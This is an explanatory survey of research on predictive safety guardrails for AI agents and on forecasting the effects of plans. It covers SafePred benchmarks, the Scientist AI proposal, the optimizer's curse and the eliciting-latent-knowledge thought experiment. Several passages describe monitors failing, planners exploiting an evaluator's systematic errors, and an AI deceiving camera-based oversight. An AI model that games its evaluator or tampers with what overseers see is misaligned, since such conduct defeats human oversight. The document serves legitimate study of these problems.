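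The model then lists the rules that the action would break, and the system converts the list into a risk score. If the score is above a threshold, which is 0.7 in the published examples, the agent receives an explanation and a suggested alternative. The agent then revises its plan and proposes another action, which goes through the same check.

In one example, an agent was about to run a script that needed an administrator's password. SafePred predicted that the agent would type the word "password" at the prompt, scored the action 0.8 and blocked it. On its next attempt, the agent stopped at the prompt and waited for the user.

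Chen and colleagues tested SafePred on two benchmarks, with OpenAI's GPT-4o as the agent. OS-Harm covers attacks and the agent's own mistakes, while WASP covers prompt injection, in which an attacker plants instructions in a web page.

| | No guard | Reactive guard (HarmonyGuard) | SafePred |
|---|---|---|---|
| OS-Harm, followed the rules | 87.0% | 93.0% | 99.0% |
| OS-Harm, completed the task | 22.0% | 24.0% | 35.0% |
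| WASP, followed the rules | 54.8% | 92.9% | 97.6% |
| WASP, completed the task | 63.1% | 76.2% | 97.6% |

The agent completed more tasks with SafePred, partly because the feedback helped it stop repeating the same actions. SafePred also raised the average number of tokens (the units of text a model processes) per task from about 133,000 to 248,000. In a separate test, it wrongly flagged 4.5% of safe actions.

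These results are weak evidence about delayed harm, which is the main reason for having a predictive guardrail. Chen and colleagues classify all the WASP attacks as short-term risks. They identify 44 OS-Harm tasks with long-term risks, but the unguarded agent already followed the rules in 41 of them. With SafePred, the agent followed the rules in all 44. A general safety warning in the prompt had the same effect, but the agent then completed only one task. Chen and colleagues report a 35% completion rate for SafePred on these tasks, but that is the figure for the whole benchmark. Their other numbers imply that the agent completed 11 of the 44 tasks (25%) with SafePred, compared with 10 for the unguarded agent.

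Chen and colleagues acknowledge that existing benchmarks rarely include delayed harms. They also took SafePred's rules from the papers that introduced the benchmarks, so the rules matched the violations in the tests. Someone approving a new plan seldom has a list of rules that matches the plan's possible harms so closely.

### Optional and enforced forecasts

*Predictive Safety Guardrails Do Not Always Make LLM Agents Safer* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) compared agents that worked without forecasts, agents that could ask for one, and agents whose actions had to pass a predictive check modelled on SafePred. In the main comparison, the same language model served as agent and predictor. The table gives two scores out of 100 for digital workflows such as filing a compliance report, the first for staying within limits on tools, files and information, and the second for completing the task.

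| Agent | No forecasts | Optional | Enforced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | 76.8 / 83.6 | 73.4 / 84.4 | 85.1 / 82.4 |
| Gemini-3.7-Flash | 69.5 / 88.1 | 70.1 / 88.2 | 72.2 / 88.2 |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 64.4 / 85.7 | 62.5 / 84.2 | 74.5 / 77.3 |
| GPT-5.6-Terra | 72.5 / 89.8 | 75.1 / 83.3 | 78.3 / 85.2 |

Enforced checks raised the safety score for all four agents but lowered completion for three. The agents also used 6.3 times as many tokens as they did without forecasts. In simulated household tasks, they used about three times as many, and only Gemini's rate of finishing tasks safely improved, from 20% to 33%. The rate fell for the other three agents, though not always by much.

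Letting agents request forecasts made little difference to safety, partly because they often didn't request them. They asked for forecasts in 25% to 47% of the digital workflows and at most 16% of the household tasks, where GPT-5.6-Terra never asked. In the workflows, agents usually changed their next action after a forecast, but at most a fifth of the recorded outcomes were corrections from unsafe to safe.

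*Current Agents Fail to Leverage World Model as Tool for Foresight* (Qian, Acikgoz and colleagues, 2026) found the same reluctance even when the forecasts were perfect. Nine older models could try out actions in an exact copy of a game or simulated room before acting. GPT-5 used the copy in 21% of tasks, and its average success rate barely changed, from 47% to 48%. Llama-4-Maverick used it in nearly all tasks, and its success rate fell from 35% to 27%. Forcing the agents to simulate first lowered average performance further.

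Some agents kept replanning without making progress. Others simulated only the action they already favoured and treated a plausible result as confirmation. Qian and colleagues suggest having agents simulate several options and compare them.

Zhao and colleagues saw agents use forecasts as reassurance too. One agent asked for a forecast because it was about to file a compliance report that it couldn't withdraw. The predictor gave a risk of zero, the agent filed the report, and the benchmark recorded a breach of an access rule.

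An enforced check can also fail. In a household task, the guard stopped an agent from pouring water near a live power strip and advised switching the strip off. That wasn't possible in the simulator, so the agent repeated its proposal to pour the water. This time the predictor scored the risk at 0.45, below the 0.7 threshold, although the strip was still on. The agent poured the water and failed the safety check.

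### Recall further ahead

Zhao and colleagues also used recorded runs to test whether the predictors could tell if a particular action would break a rule. The action was either the proposed one or a later one, up to six actions ahead in the digital workflows. For several models, recall dropped sharply after the first action. Overall accuracy held up better because most actions were harmless, so a model could miss many risky ones and still be right most of the time. Qwen-AgentWorld's recall stayed comparatively stable when it judged the later action directly.

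Prediction is difficult partly because the predictor has to guess both what the agent will do next and whether it will do harm. An approver with a complete written plan can give the predictor the later steps, so recall might fall less. But the shop's written plan would still leave out the clerk's deletion.

### Replacing the explanations with irrelevant text

To find out why enforced checks help, Zhao and colleagues tampered with the feedback. These are the scores with Qwen3.5-27B as the agent:

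| Feedback | Safety | Completion |
|---|---|---|
| No forecasts | 76.8 | 83.6 |
| Normal forecasts | 85.1 | 82.4 |
| Irrelevant text | 88.6 | 71.9 |
| Reversed forecasts | 90.1 | 13.7 |
| Results from a sandbox | 84.7 | 78.3 |

Irrelevant text, such as a remark that the workspace contains several folders, led to a higher safety score than real explanations did. The predictions may still have been useful, because Zhao and colleagues removed the explanation, the advice and the numerical score but kept the predictor's judgment of whether the action was risky, so the guard could still block the same kinds of action without giving a useful reason.

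Reversing the forecasts also changed that judgment, so the guard blocked actions the predictor had rated safe and allowed those it had rated risky. The safety score was still high because it falls only when the agent breaks a limit, and this agent got very little done.

For Qwen, much of the safety gain therefore seems to come from stopping the agent, while a good explanation helps it find another way to finish the task. GLM showed a similar pattern, but with Gemini, irrelevant text lowered both scores, so the explanations mattered for its safety. No condition blocked the same number of actions at random, so it is unclear how much of the gain depends on predicting which actions to block.

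In the sandbox condition, the system ran each proposed action in a separate copy of the environment and reported what happened. This made Qwen and GLM no safer than forecasts did, but it raised Gemini's safety score from 72.2 to 82.4. Testing one action at a time can't rule out a violation at a later step, or one that the sandbox's checks don't cover.

### False alarms over many actions

Suppose a guard with 80% recall and a 5% false alarm rate checks 10,000 actions, of which 1% are harmful. It stops 80 of the 100 harmful actions, but also 495 of the 9,900 harmless ones, so most of its stops are needless, as with the shop's migration checker. Some models have lower recall. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 caught 48% of the unsafe single actions in OSGuard.

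A guard that checks every action has many chances to interrupt a task. If it wrongly flags about 5% of harmless actions, and these errors are independent, a harmless task with 50 actions has a 92% chance of being stopped at least once. People who have to review each stop may start approving the actions without reading them.

Raising the threshold reduces false alarms but lets more harmful actions through. Suppose a higher threshold lowers recall to 60% and the false alarm rate to 1%. The guard then misses 20 more harmful actions and avoids 396 needless stops. That is an improvement only if one missed harmful action is less bad than about 20 needless stops.

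If the guard estimates the probability of harm, p, the same comparison gives a threshold for each action. Let C be the cost of a needless stop and L the loss if a harmful action goes ahead. Blocking is cheaper on average when

p > C / (C + L)

A guard should block an action when its probability of harm exceeds C/(C + L), where C is the cost of blocking a harmless action and L is the loss from allowing a harmful one. If C is $10 and L is $990, the threshold is 1%. L is smaller when someone can undo the damage, which raises the threshold. The formula works only if the probabilities are well calibrated, and it doesn't apply to SafePred's score, which measures the severity of the predicted violations.

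### Estimating the probability of harm

*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and colleagues, proposes a guard built on such probabilities. Its predictor, called Scientist AI, would be non-agentic, meaning that its developers would train it to explain data and estimate what is true without giving it goals. A predictor with goals might understate the danger of plans that served them.

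Nobody can list every unacceptable behaviour, so people have to give the guard general rules, which are open to interpretation. Under the proposal, the guard would estimate the probability that an action violates at least one plausible interpretation of the rules, and reject the action if that probability is above a threshold. The threshold should be stricter when the estimate is uncertain.

Suppose the shop's rule is "do not disrupt customers". Disruption could mean only lost or damaged orders, or it could also include the four-minute lock. If the guard treats the broader interpretation as plausible, it will block almost every migration that locks the database. Deciding which interpretations are plausible can therefore matter as much as choosing the threshold.

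The predictor may also be unsure how the world works. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024), in *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, compare this to a committee of wise people, one of whom has the correct theory, though nobody knows which. Taking a vote could bury a correct warning from a minority. Using the most alarming member's estimate would be safe, but it could give too much weight to an implausible theory. They instead multiply each theory's plausibility by the probability of harm it predicts, and use the prediction of the theory with the largest product. For the migration, the calculation might look like this:

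| Theory | Plausibility | Probability of harm | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing relies on the rule | 0.70 | 0.01 | 0.007 |
| A monthly report relies on it | 0.25 | 0.20 | 0.050 |
| Billing relies on it | 0.05 | 0.90 | 0.045 |

The weighted average is about 10%, but the second theory has the largest product, so the cautious estimate is 20%. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues prove that this estimate will be at least as high as the probability under the true theory, provided that the true theory is among those considered and there is enough independent data. There is too little data here for that guarantee to apply. If billing does rely on the rule, the true probability is 90% and the cautious estimate is far too low.

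A newer version of the proposal, by Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, compares acting with not acting. The guard blocks an action when

log(p₁ / (1 − p₁)) − log(p₀ / (1 − p₀)) > α

where p₁ is the probability of harm if the action goes ahead, p₀ is the probability if it doesn't, and α is the threshold. If the migration raises the probability of harm from 1% to 2%, the difference is about 0.70. A rise from one in a million to two in a million gives nearly the same result, 0.69, so a single value of α treats the two increases almost alike.

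Training would never reward this predictor for the effects of its answers. Bengio, Richardson and colleagues prove that, under their assumptions, such training is unlikely to produce a predictor that makes the guard dangerous by systematically understating harm. They specify what preparing the training data must achieve, but they don't give a complete algorithm for doing it. *AI Safety* (2026), which uses approving a software patch as its example, recommends supplementing the predictor's assessments with partly independent controls.

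The proof doesn't cover deliberate misuse or honest mistakes caused by too little data or computing power, such as failing to notice that billing relies on the rule.

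## Language models as forecasters of social and economic effects

Some plans help or harm mainly through how people respond, which can't be reproduced in a copy of a database. Suppose an AI system proposes that the shop charge $5 for delivery. The owner could ask a language model to forecast an event ("Will consumer spending fall next quarter?"), estimate the effect of an intervention ("How many orders would we lose if we added the charge?"), or simulate someone the plan affects ("You are a 39-year-old customer with two children. Would you still order?"). Researchers have tested models on all three tasks, and a model that does well at one can do badly at another.

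### Forecasting events

ForecastBench is an ongoing contest in which AI systems answer questions about future events. Half the questions come from data series such as share prices, and the other half from prediction markets and similar platforms, where many people bet or vote on what will happen.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* (July 2026) compares the benchmark's AI entries with superforecasters, people with exceptional forecasting records. Systems from Cassi AI, xAI and Google DeepMind performed at a level statistically indistinguishable from theirs. Cassi's system also ranked above the superforecasters' median forecast on market questions, which often require judgment about one-off events.

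Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' predictions, disputes the comparison in *Not So Fast*. It points out that the human forecasts date from July 2024 and that the superforecasters worked largely alone, although they normally discuss questions and revise their answers. The institute acknowledges that its statistical adjustment for the time gap becomes less reliable every month. It planned to collect new human forecasts in autumn 2026, but no results seem to be out yet.

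Good Judgment also objects that the prompts include market prices. The forecasts of one older model, GPT-4.5, had a correlation of 0.994 with the prices it saw. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026) calculates that a forecaster who repeated the price in the prompt would score about 70.9 on the benchmark's scale, where always answering 50% scores 50. Three-quarters of the entries on the leaderboard did no better than that. The superforecasters, who also saw the prices, scored 75.6, and Cassi's system scored 76.6. The institute's own baseline models typically scored 68.1 with the price and 51.5 without it.

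No prediction market covers whether the shop's customers will accept a delivery charge, so an approver would have to rely on a system's ability to forecast without a market price. The leading systems search for evidence and combine several models, so they may lose less accuracy without that price than the baseline models do.

A comparison with new human forecasts was also close. In *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, Wilson (2026) reports that ten professional forecasters at Metaculus, a forecasting platform, beat a team of the ten best bots by 0.26 points per question, a difference that could easily be due to chance. In the second quarter of 2025, the professionals had led by 20 points. Four of the ten professionals still beat every individual bot.

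### Forecasting the effects of an intervention

In *Large Language Models Can Predict the Results of Social Science Experiments* (Nature, 2026), Ashwini Ashokkumar and colleagues collected 70 American survey experiments with 469 measured effects and about 119,000 participants. They had GPT-4 answer as a range of Americans would under each condition of an experiment. The predicted effect was the difference in the average simulated answer between conditions.

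GPT-4's predictions correlated strongly with the real effects and were about as accurate as pooled human forecasts. The correlation remained high for studies that were not public when GPT-4's training data ended, so the model wasn't just reproducing results from its training data. The correlation was lower for a second collection of studies, 15 megastudies that each tested many interventions side by side, but it was still similar to that of pooled expert forecasts.

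The predicted effects were too large. Steve Bickley, an economist at the Queensland University of Technology, puts the factor at about two. Suppose two leaflets would raise recycling by 2 and 4 percentage points, and a model predicts 4 and 8. The model ranks the leaflets correctly, but a city that needs a rise of 5 points to cover its costs would print the second leaflet and lose money. Halving the predictions would correct this if the model overestimates every effect by the same factor.

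*Forecasting Social Science* (DellaVigna and Vivalt, 2025) analysed 53,298 forecasts of social science projects, mostly made before anyone knew the results, and found that people also overestimated effects on average. Even so, the average forecast for a project was a good guide to its result. Expertise in the relevant field didn't improve accuracy, and more confident forecasters were less accurate. *Simple models predict behavior at least as well as behavioral scientists* (2022) found that behavioural scientists consistently did no better than simple rules, and often did worse.

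Bickley notes that in the Nature study, the combination of GPT-4's predictions and human forecasts was more accurate than either alone. A model therefore doesn't have to be very accurate to be useful alongside human judgment.

### Vivalt's test on new economics papers

Vivalt (2026), in *Can Artificial Intelligence Forecast Treatment Effects in Economics?*, asked newer models to predict effects directly, without simulating participants. The models had no internet access. They read plans that researchers had registered before their studies ended, and predicted results that first became public in 2026, after the models' training cutoff. Almost all the studies were randomised experiments.

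The main sample has 1,459 questions from 36 papers. Vivalt measures errors in standard deviations, which reflect how much an outcome varies from person to person. If the standard deviation of customers' monthly spending is $100, an error of 0.05 is $5. The table compares the newest model, GPT-6 Astra, with a rule that predicts the average effect in the other papers, using the 862 questions from the 21 papers that came out after April 2026.

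| | Median error | Average error | Mean squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 0.053 | 0.098 | 0.021 |
| Average of the other papers | 0.082 | 0.122 | 0.035 |

Some of the error comes from the experiments, whose results would vary if researchers repeated them with different people. Where Vivalt could subtract this noise, Astra's mean squared error was 0.0145 and the rule's was 0.032. The rule is a weak baseline, however, because it uses no information about the intervention. A harder test would compare the models with experts forecasting the same studies.

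The models were also fairly well calibrated. Each gave a range that should contain the result 80% of the time. For five of the six models, the ranges contained it between 75% and 83% of the time, but for GPT-5.1, the oldest, they did so only 65% of the time. Errors tended to be larger where the ranges were wider, so an approver can treat a wide range as a warning that the forecast may be far off.

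Astra's average error is nearly twice its median error because it was far off on some questions. Mean squared error gives these large misses even more weight. If 20 papers each have an error of 0.05 and one has an error of 0.5, that one accounts for five-sixths of the total squared error. Vivalt found that a few outlying papers drove the mean squared errors, though Astra's figure stayed between 0.018 and 0.022 when any single paper was left out.

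The outliers help address the worry that the models had already seen some of the results. Models would forecast those results unusually well, so Vivalt removed the best-predicted papers, up to about half the sample. The models' forecasts were still more accurate than the average of the remaining papers. For an approver, though, the outliers are the main concern, because one plan whose effect is far larger than predicted can do more damage than many plans with small forecast errors.

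Two features of the sample limit what an approver can infer from it. The studies had detailed written plans, and models tended to do better when the plans were longer. Also, few of the interventions had harmful effects, presumably because researchers mostly test things they expect to help, so a model could do well on this sample without being good at spotting plans that backfire.

### Realistic answers can give the wrong effect

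Companies and researchers also use models as stand-ins for customers or voters, and often check them by comparing simulated answers with real ones. This check can pass a simulation that gets the effect of a plan badly wrong. Suppose the shop asks whether customers would order again:

| | No delivery charge | $5 charge | Effect of the charge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real customers | 60% | 50% | −10 points |
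| Simulation A | 75% | 65% | −10 points |
| Simulation B | 57% | 55% | −2 points |

Simulation B is much closer to the real answers in both conditions, but it predicts that the charge does almost no harm. Simulation A is 15 points too high in both conditions, so the error cancels out and its estimate of the charge's effect is exactly right.

In *Statistical realism is not evidence that LLMs can estimate treatment effects*, Li and Ji (2026) tested three language models on data from an experiment with 59,508 participants in 62 countries. The experiment had tested 11 ways of changing people's views and behaviour on climate change. The models received each participant's profile and predicted that person's answers. Their errors on individual answers averaged 24 to 26 points out of 100, close to the 23 to 24 points of ordinary regression models fitted to human data. But their errors on the effects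 of the interventions were about 9 points, roughly twice those of the regressions.

Across countries, the accuracy of the simulated answers had a correlation of only 0.10 with the accuracy of the estimated effects. When Li and Ji added real answers from similar people to the prompts, the simulated answers became more accurate, so someone choosing a prompt by how realistic its answers were would have chosen this one. But the errors in the estimated effects grew in eight of nine combinations of model and outcome.

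Part of the explanation is that the models overestimated how closely people's behaviour follows their beliefs. Among the real participants, belief in climate change correlated at 0.11 with the effort they put into a task that led to tree planting. In one model's simulated data the correlation was 0.39, and it rose to 0.75 when the prompt told the model to reason from values to behaviour. A model with this bias may predict that a message that changes minds will also change behaviour. Telling the model that behaviour changes less than attitudes didn't reliably help.

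The three models were small and old, including GPT-4o-mini and Claude 3 Haiku, so stronger ones may estimate effects better. The result also doesn't contradict the Nature study, which compared predicted effects with measured ones. Li and Ji recommend that comparison instead of checking whether simulated people sound real. Where no measured effects exist, they suggest a small pilot with real people or a comparison with similar experiments.

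Simulations can still help decide what to test. Zhu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Using Language Models to Predict Group Experiment Results*, had GPT-4o play groups of people discussing foreign policy decisions. In five of six comparisons, a change in the scenario shifted the simulated groups' responses in the same direction as those of human groups, though the simulated effect could be too large or too small. For the shop, that might be enough to choose which of several charges to try first, but not to decide whether the charge would pay for itself.

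### When approval carries information

Even an accurate forecast can mislead if it answers "what happens if the owner approves this plan?" and the owner knows something the forecaster doesn't. Suppose demand next year is equally likely to be strong or weak. The delivery charge would lower the shop's profit by $10,000 either way, because it drives customers away:

| | Strong demand | Weak demand |
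|---|---|---|
| With the charge | $90,000 | $50,000 |
| Without the charge | $100,000 | $60,000 |

Before deciding, the owner will see advance orders that show which kind of year is coming. Strong orders make the owner confident enough to approve the charge 80% of the time, while weak orders make the owner cautious enough to approve it only 20% of the time. The forecaster knows these approval rates but hasn't seen the orders.

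If the owner approves the charge, there is an 80% chance that demand is strong, so expected profit is 0.8 × $90,000 + 0.2 × $50,000 = $82,000. If the owner refuses, there is an 80% chance that demand is weak, so expected profit is 0.2 × $100,000 + 0.8 × $60,000 = $68,000. Approval therefore seems to be worth $14,000. But imposing the charge regardless of demand would give an average profit of $70,000, compared with $80,000 without it. Both conditional forecasts are correct, but an owner who used them to decide would approve the charge and lose an average of $10,000.

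The shop can avoid this mistake by showing the forecaster the advance orders. If orders are strong, the forecast would be $90,000 with the charge and $100,000 without it, which correctly favours refusal. The owner can also ask what would happen if a coin toss decided whether to add the charge, since the toss reveals nothing about demand.

When the owner can't write down everything that will influence the decision, a forecaster can try to cover the likely influences. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) describes making separate forecasts for many combinations of background conditions, then comparing cases that differ only in the decision. Ten yes-or-no conditions give 1,024 combinations, too many for people to forecast in practice but manageable for an AI system. At least one company does something like this, but nobody has published a study of how well it works.

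A forecaster who cares which plan wins may also be dishonest. If the shop always adopts the plan with the best forecast, nobody learns whether a pessimistic forecast about a rejected plan was right, so the forecaster can talk a plan down without penalty. *Securities Based Decision Markets* (2021) explains that a partly random decision rule can restore the incentive to be honest. The shop could still choose the plan with the best forecast most of the time, as long as every plan had some chance of being chosen.

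### Replaying the same world

Researchers can rarely check a forecast of what would have happened under a different decision, because only one decision is carried out. Lee, Merrill and colleagues (2026) used simulated worlds instead in *ForecastBench-Sim*. They paused a simulation, gave 24 models a written report on its state, and asked what would happen next. They then ran the simulation forward from that point about 1,000 times with different random events. If a fire broke out in 30 of those runs, the correct probability was 3%.

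One simulation was of an epidemic among 5,000 people, and the models had to predict infections after a vaccination campaign. All 23 models compared beat a forecast that ignored the vaccine. Without vaccination, only 7 of 24 beat textbook epidemic equations that used only the information in the written report. Where such equations exist, an approver may get a better forecast by having a model run them than by asking it for a direct prediction.

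Lee and colleagues told models one fact about the future of a strategy game and let them revise a related forecast. When the fact made a real difference, the models usually moved their forecasts in the right direction, but by the wrong amount. On average, the revised forecasts were no more accurate than the originals. This fits Alexander's report of earlier evidence that models did significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones.

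The models also overestimated the probability of rare events, though stronger models did so less. In a city simulator, the events that Lee and colleagues classed as rare had an average probability of 1.5%, but the models' average forecasts ranged from 5% to 30%. A guard that used these forecasts to block plans with more than a 3% chance of disaster would block many that it should allow.

By contrast, the models underestimated quantities that could grow. Results should exceed a forecaster's 75th percentile a quarter of the time, but they did so 56% of the time at the longest range in the strategy game and 82% of the time at 20 weeks with historical American measles figures. A model could therefore raise too many alarms about unlikely disasters and still underestimate how far a growing problem will spread.

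Lee and colleagues ran most of the models with the least reasoning their settings allowed, so the models might do better with more. The models also received only a summary of each world, while the correct probabilities depended on its full state.

### Naming the side effects

In all these tests, the researchers had already chosen the outcomes, and the forecaster only had to supply a number. Vivalt's questions covered the main results, secondary outcomes and particular groups of people, but another AI system had drawn them from the study plans, so somebody had already thought to measure each one. A forecast could be accurate about how many orders the shop would lose from a delivery charge and still omit that housebound customers would go without groceries.

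In some software research, the model does have to find the affected parts itself. *Software World Models* (2026) trains a language model to predict the "blast set" of a proposed change, the parts of a system that the change will affect. A program then scores the prediction against what happened when the change ran. For the shop's migration, a correct blast set would include billing, even if nobody had asked about it.

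There seems to be no comparable test for social plans. Scoring one would be difficult, because no program can list everything that a delivery charge changed in a town. If a model predicted that neighbours would start placing joint orders, and nobody had counted joint orders, researchers couldn't tell whether the prediction was correct or a false alarm. They could start by hiding some of the outcomes that a finished study measured and checking whether a model names them. That would measure recall only for effects that someone had thought to measure.

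## Why the plan with the best forecast tends to disappoint

An AI planner can draft a thousand delivery schedules for the shop in the time a manager needs to draft one. Suppose an evaluator forecasts how much each schedule would save, and the owner picks the one with the highest forecast. The real saving will probably fall short of that forecast, even if the evaluator's forecasts are right on average. James Smith and Robert Winkler named this the optimizer's curse in 2006.

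A plan usually gets the highest forecast partly because it is good and partly because the forecast error happened to favour it. *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse* (Ben-Haim, 2019) gives a short proof. It compares the chosen plan with the plan that is truly best. The chosen plan's forecast is at least as high and its true value is no higher, so its error (forecast minus true value) is at least as large. Which plan is truly best doesn't depend on the forecasts, so that plan's error averages zero, and the chosen plan's error therefore averages zero or more.

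In Smith and Winkler's simplest example, three plans are equally good and the forecast errors follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1. The highest forecast is too high by 0.85 on average, or by 1.54 with ten plans. This overestimate is smaller when one plan is clearly better, because that plan will usually have the highest forecast even without a favorable error. But it shrinks more slowly than the original paper reported. For plans worth −1, 0 and 1, *Correction to: "The Optimizer's Curse"* (Smith and Winkler, 2007) raised the average overestimate from 0.22 to 0.54.

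Auctions have a similar problem, called the winner's curse, in which the highest bidder is often the one who overestimated the item's value the most. *Decision System Engineering* (2026) cites classroom auctions of a jar worth $8.00, where the average winning bid was $10.01.

### Ten schedules and a thousand

Suppose the schedules' real savings and the forecast errors are both normally distributed, each with a standard deviation of $1,000. The table shows average results relative to the saving of an average schedule.

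| Schedules compared | Winner's forecast | Winner's real saving | Saving of the truly best schedule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | $2,180 | $1,090 | $1,540 |
| 1,000 | $4,580 | $2,290 | $3,240 |

In both rows, half of the winner's lead is luck, because luck and merit vary equally. Comparing more schedules is still worthwhile, since the real saving more than doubles. But the shortfall also more than doubles, which is a problem if the owner has already spent the forecast saving.

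The usual correction is shrinkage, which moves each forecast towards the average:

expected true value = m + (s² / (s² + e²)) × (forecast − m)

Here m is the average plan's value, s is the standard deviation of the true values, and e is the standard deviation of the forecast errors. In the example the fraction is one half, so a forecast of $4,580 above average becomes $2,290 above average.

If every forecast is equally reliable, shrinkage lowers the owner's expectations without changing the choice. It can change the choice when some forecasts are less reliable than others. Suppose a familiar schedule has a forecast of $1,500 above average, with e = $500, and an untried one has a forecast of $2,500 above average, with e = $2,000. The fractions are 0.8 and 0.2, so the corrected forecasts are $1,200 and $500, and the familiar schedule is the better choice.

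Ben-Haim points out that m, s and e are hard to find. *Breaking the Winner's Curse with Bayesian Hybrid Shrinkage* (Mudd, Friedberg and colleagues, 2025) describes work at Meta, where many past online experiments can provide these numbers. The method adjusts the amount of shrinkage for each experiment because a poor starting assumption could still distort the results. A company considering a new kind of plan has much less evidence for estimating the numbers. The formula also assumes that forecasts are right on average, so optimistic ones, such as many project budgets, need a further correction.

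### When huge errors are not rare enough

If errors are normally distributed, about one forecast in 3.5 million is too high by more than five standard deviations. Errors are heavy-tailed when extreme values are much more common than that. As a simple stand-in for heavy-tailed errors, suppose one forecast in 1,000 contains a bug, such as a misplaced decimal point, that adds a random amount between $50,000 and $1 million. Everything else is as before.

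| Schedules compared | Chance of at least one bug | Winner's real saving | Without bugs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1% | $1,080 | $1,090 |
| 100 | 10% | $1,600 | $1,770 |
| 1,000 | 63% | $840 | $2,290 |
| 10,000 | almost 100% | about $0 | $2,720 |

A schedule with a bug in its forecast always ranks above those without one, and the bug is unrelated to the schedule's quality. Past a certain point, comparing more schedules makes the chosen one worse, until it is no better than a schedule picked at random.

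Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026) prove a general version in *Whether or Where?* for the common practice of generating many answers with a language model and keeping the one a scoring model rates highest. If the scoring errors are independent of the answers' true quality, the quality of the kept answer continues to rise with the number of answers when the errors are normally distributed, but eventually falls back to the average when they are heavy-tailed. In their tests on public data, such declines were rare and occurred only in code generation. In a separate test, where a scoring model saw answers to mathematics problems without the questions, accuracy was highest when it chose among 4 answers and about six percentage points lower when it chose among 256.

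Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, likewise found no clear sign of heavy tails in two scoring models, though they warn that future models may differ. They also doubt that errors are independent of quality in practice. That dependence matters because Gui and colleagues show that if forecasts are noisiest for the worst candidates, even normally distributed errors can make the winner worse than a random pick. Forecasts for plans may well follow this pattern, since a careless plan tends to omit the details an evaluator needs.

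An evaluator's average accuracy is a poor guide to this danger. When an evaluator picks the highest-scoring of 64 plans, about half the winners come from the top 1% of its scores, so an approver needs to know how accurate the evaluator is in that range.

### Planners that find the evaluator's mistakes

Revising a plan after each forecast can be worse than picking up lucky errors, because the revisions can steer the planner towards whatever the evaluator gets wrong. Suppose an evaluator marks a migration as risky if the script contains a command to drop a foreign key. A planner told to revise the script until the forecast risk is low may copy the orders into a new table and delete the old one. This avoids the warning but still removes the foreign key that billing relies on. It can happen even if the planner isn't trying to deceive anyone. Shrinkage helps little, because the error is systematic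 and the search favours plans that exploit it.

Researchers call this model exploitation in model-based reinforcement learning, where an agent learns a model of its surroundings and uses it to plan. *Learning Dynamics Models for Model Predictive Agents* (2021) describes a planner that had to swing a ball into a cup. It often tried to pass the ball through the cup's bottom because its learned model made incorrect predictions there. Using several learned models together was not enough to prevent exploitation.

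*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) gives an exact definition. A model is exploitable if there are two policies, A and B, such that

V_real(A) > V_real(B) and V_model(B) > V_model(A)

where V is the expected total score. The paper proves that such a pair exists in any sufficiently rich set of policies, unless the model ranks them all exactly as reality does or one of the two gives every policy the same score. Restricting the choice to nearly optimal policies doesn't help.

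Many of these reversals are too small to matter. The paper therefore also works out how far ahead a planner can look without risking a reversal in which both differences are larger than ε. If each step scores between 0 and 1, it is safe when

effective number of steps < √(ε / δ)

where δ is the model's largest error in the probabilities for a single step. With ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.001, the limit is about 10 steps. By this rule, looking twice as far ahead takes a model that is four times as accurate.

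Exploitation isn't always visible in practice. *Dream-MPC* (2026) found only small differences between predicted and actual scores on one simulated control task, probably because the planner looked only a short way ahead and replanned at every step. Approving a plan in stages has a similar benefit. Another remedy, the main one in earlier work according to *Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2020), is to estimate where the model's predictions are uncertain. An evaluator could then mark down a migration that uses commands it has rarely seen, but this won't catch its confident errors.

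### The guarded vault

*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) describes a thought experiment in which the forecast is accurate but covers the wrong thing. An AI system guards a diamond in a vault full of sensors and machinery. A predictor uses the camera images so far and a proposed series of actions to predict what the camera will show. The system then carries out the actions whose predicted video people would rate highest.

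Many of the action sequences are too complicated for people to follow. One of them might let a thief take the diamond and leave a picture of it in front of the camera. The predicted video would be accurate but would appear to show a safe diamond, so people would approve the sequence. An approver has the same problem with a world model that predicts only what a system displays. If a plan silences the billing program's alerts, the predicted dashboard will look as clean as if the plan had prevented the errors.

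More cameras would help, but a capable enough planner might find a way to fool them all. Christiano and colleagues instead propose training a "reporter" that uses the predictor's internal calculations to answer questions such as "Is the diamond still in the room?" If the predictor forecasts that the camera will keep showing a diamond after the theft, those calculations must somehow reflect the tampering.

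The obvious way to train the reporter is to use cases simple enough for people to know the answer. But a direct translator and a human simulator, which are very different reporters, would both answer every such case correctly, so nothing in the training data favours the translator. A direct translator puts the predictor's information into human terms. A human simulator predicts what a person watching the video would believe, so it reports that the diamond is safe whenever the video would fool a person.

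Christiano and colleagues try to fix this with better data, and look for a counterexample to each attempt:

| Proposal | Counterexample |
|---|---|
| One person operates the vault, tries to fool the others, and then supplies the true answers. | The reporter imitates an ideal human observer, who would check for every trick a person could think of. It still misses tricks that rely on facts no person knows. |
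| AI assistants teach people more about the world, so that they can devise and label harder cases. | Training a predictor may be a cheaper way to acquire knowledge than explaining it to people, so the predictor stays ahead. |
| People adopt whatever model of the world predicts the videos best. | The best model may have no part that corresponds to "diamond", so people can't use it to answer the question. |

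Other proposals leave the data unchanged and change what training rewards. In early 2022 the Alignment Research Center (ARC), which had published the thought experiment, ran a prize competition. *ELK First Round Contest Winners* reports that ARC assessed 30 proposals from 25 people and awarded eight of them a total of $70,000. ARC's *ELK prize results* describes one idea, which was to favour reporters whose answers vary more, because a translator distinguishes a real diamond from a picture of one and a human simulator doesn't. The counterexample is a reporter that earns the reward by varying its answers at random.

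These counterexamples show that a method could fail, but not that it probably would. Christiano and colleagues chose this standard because they fear that a method that works on today's systems could fail on more capable ones with little warning. Someone approving a database migration may still reasonably accept a method that usually works.

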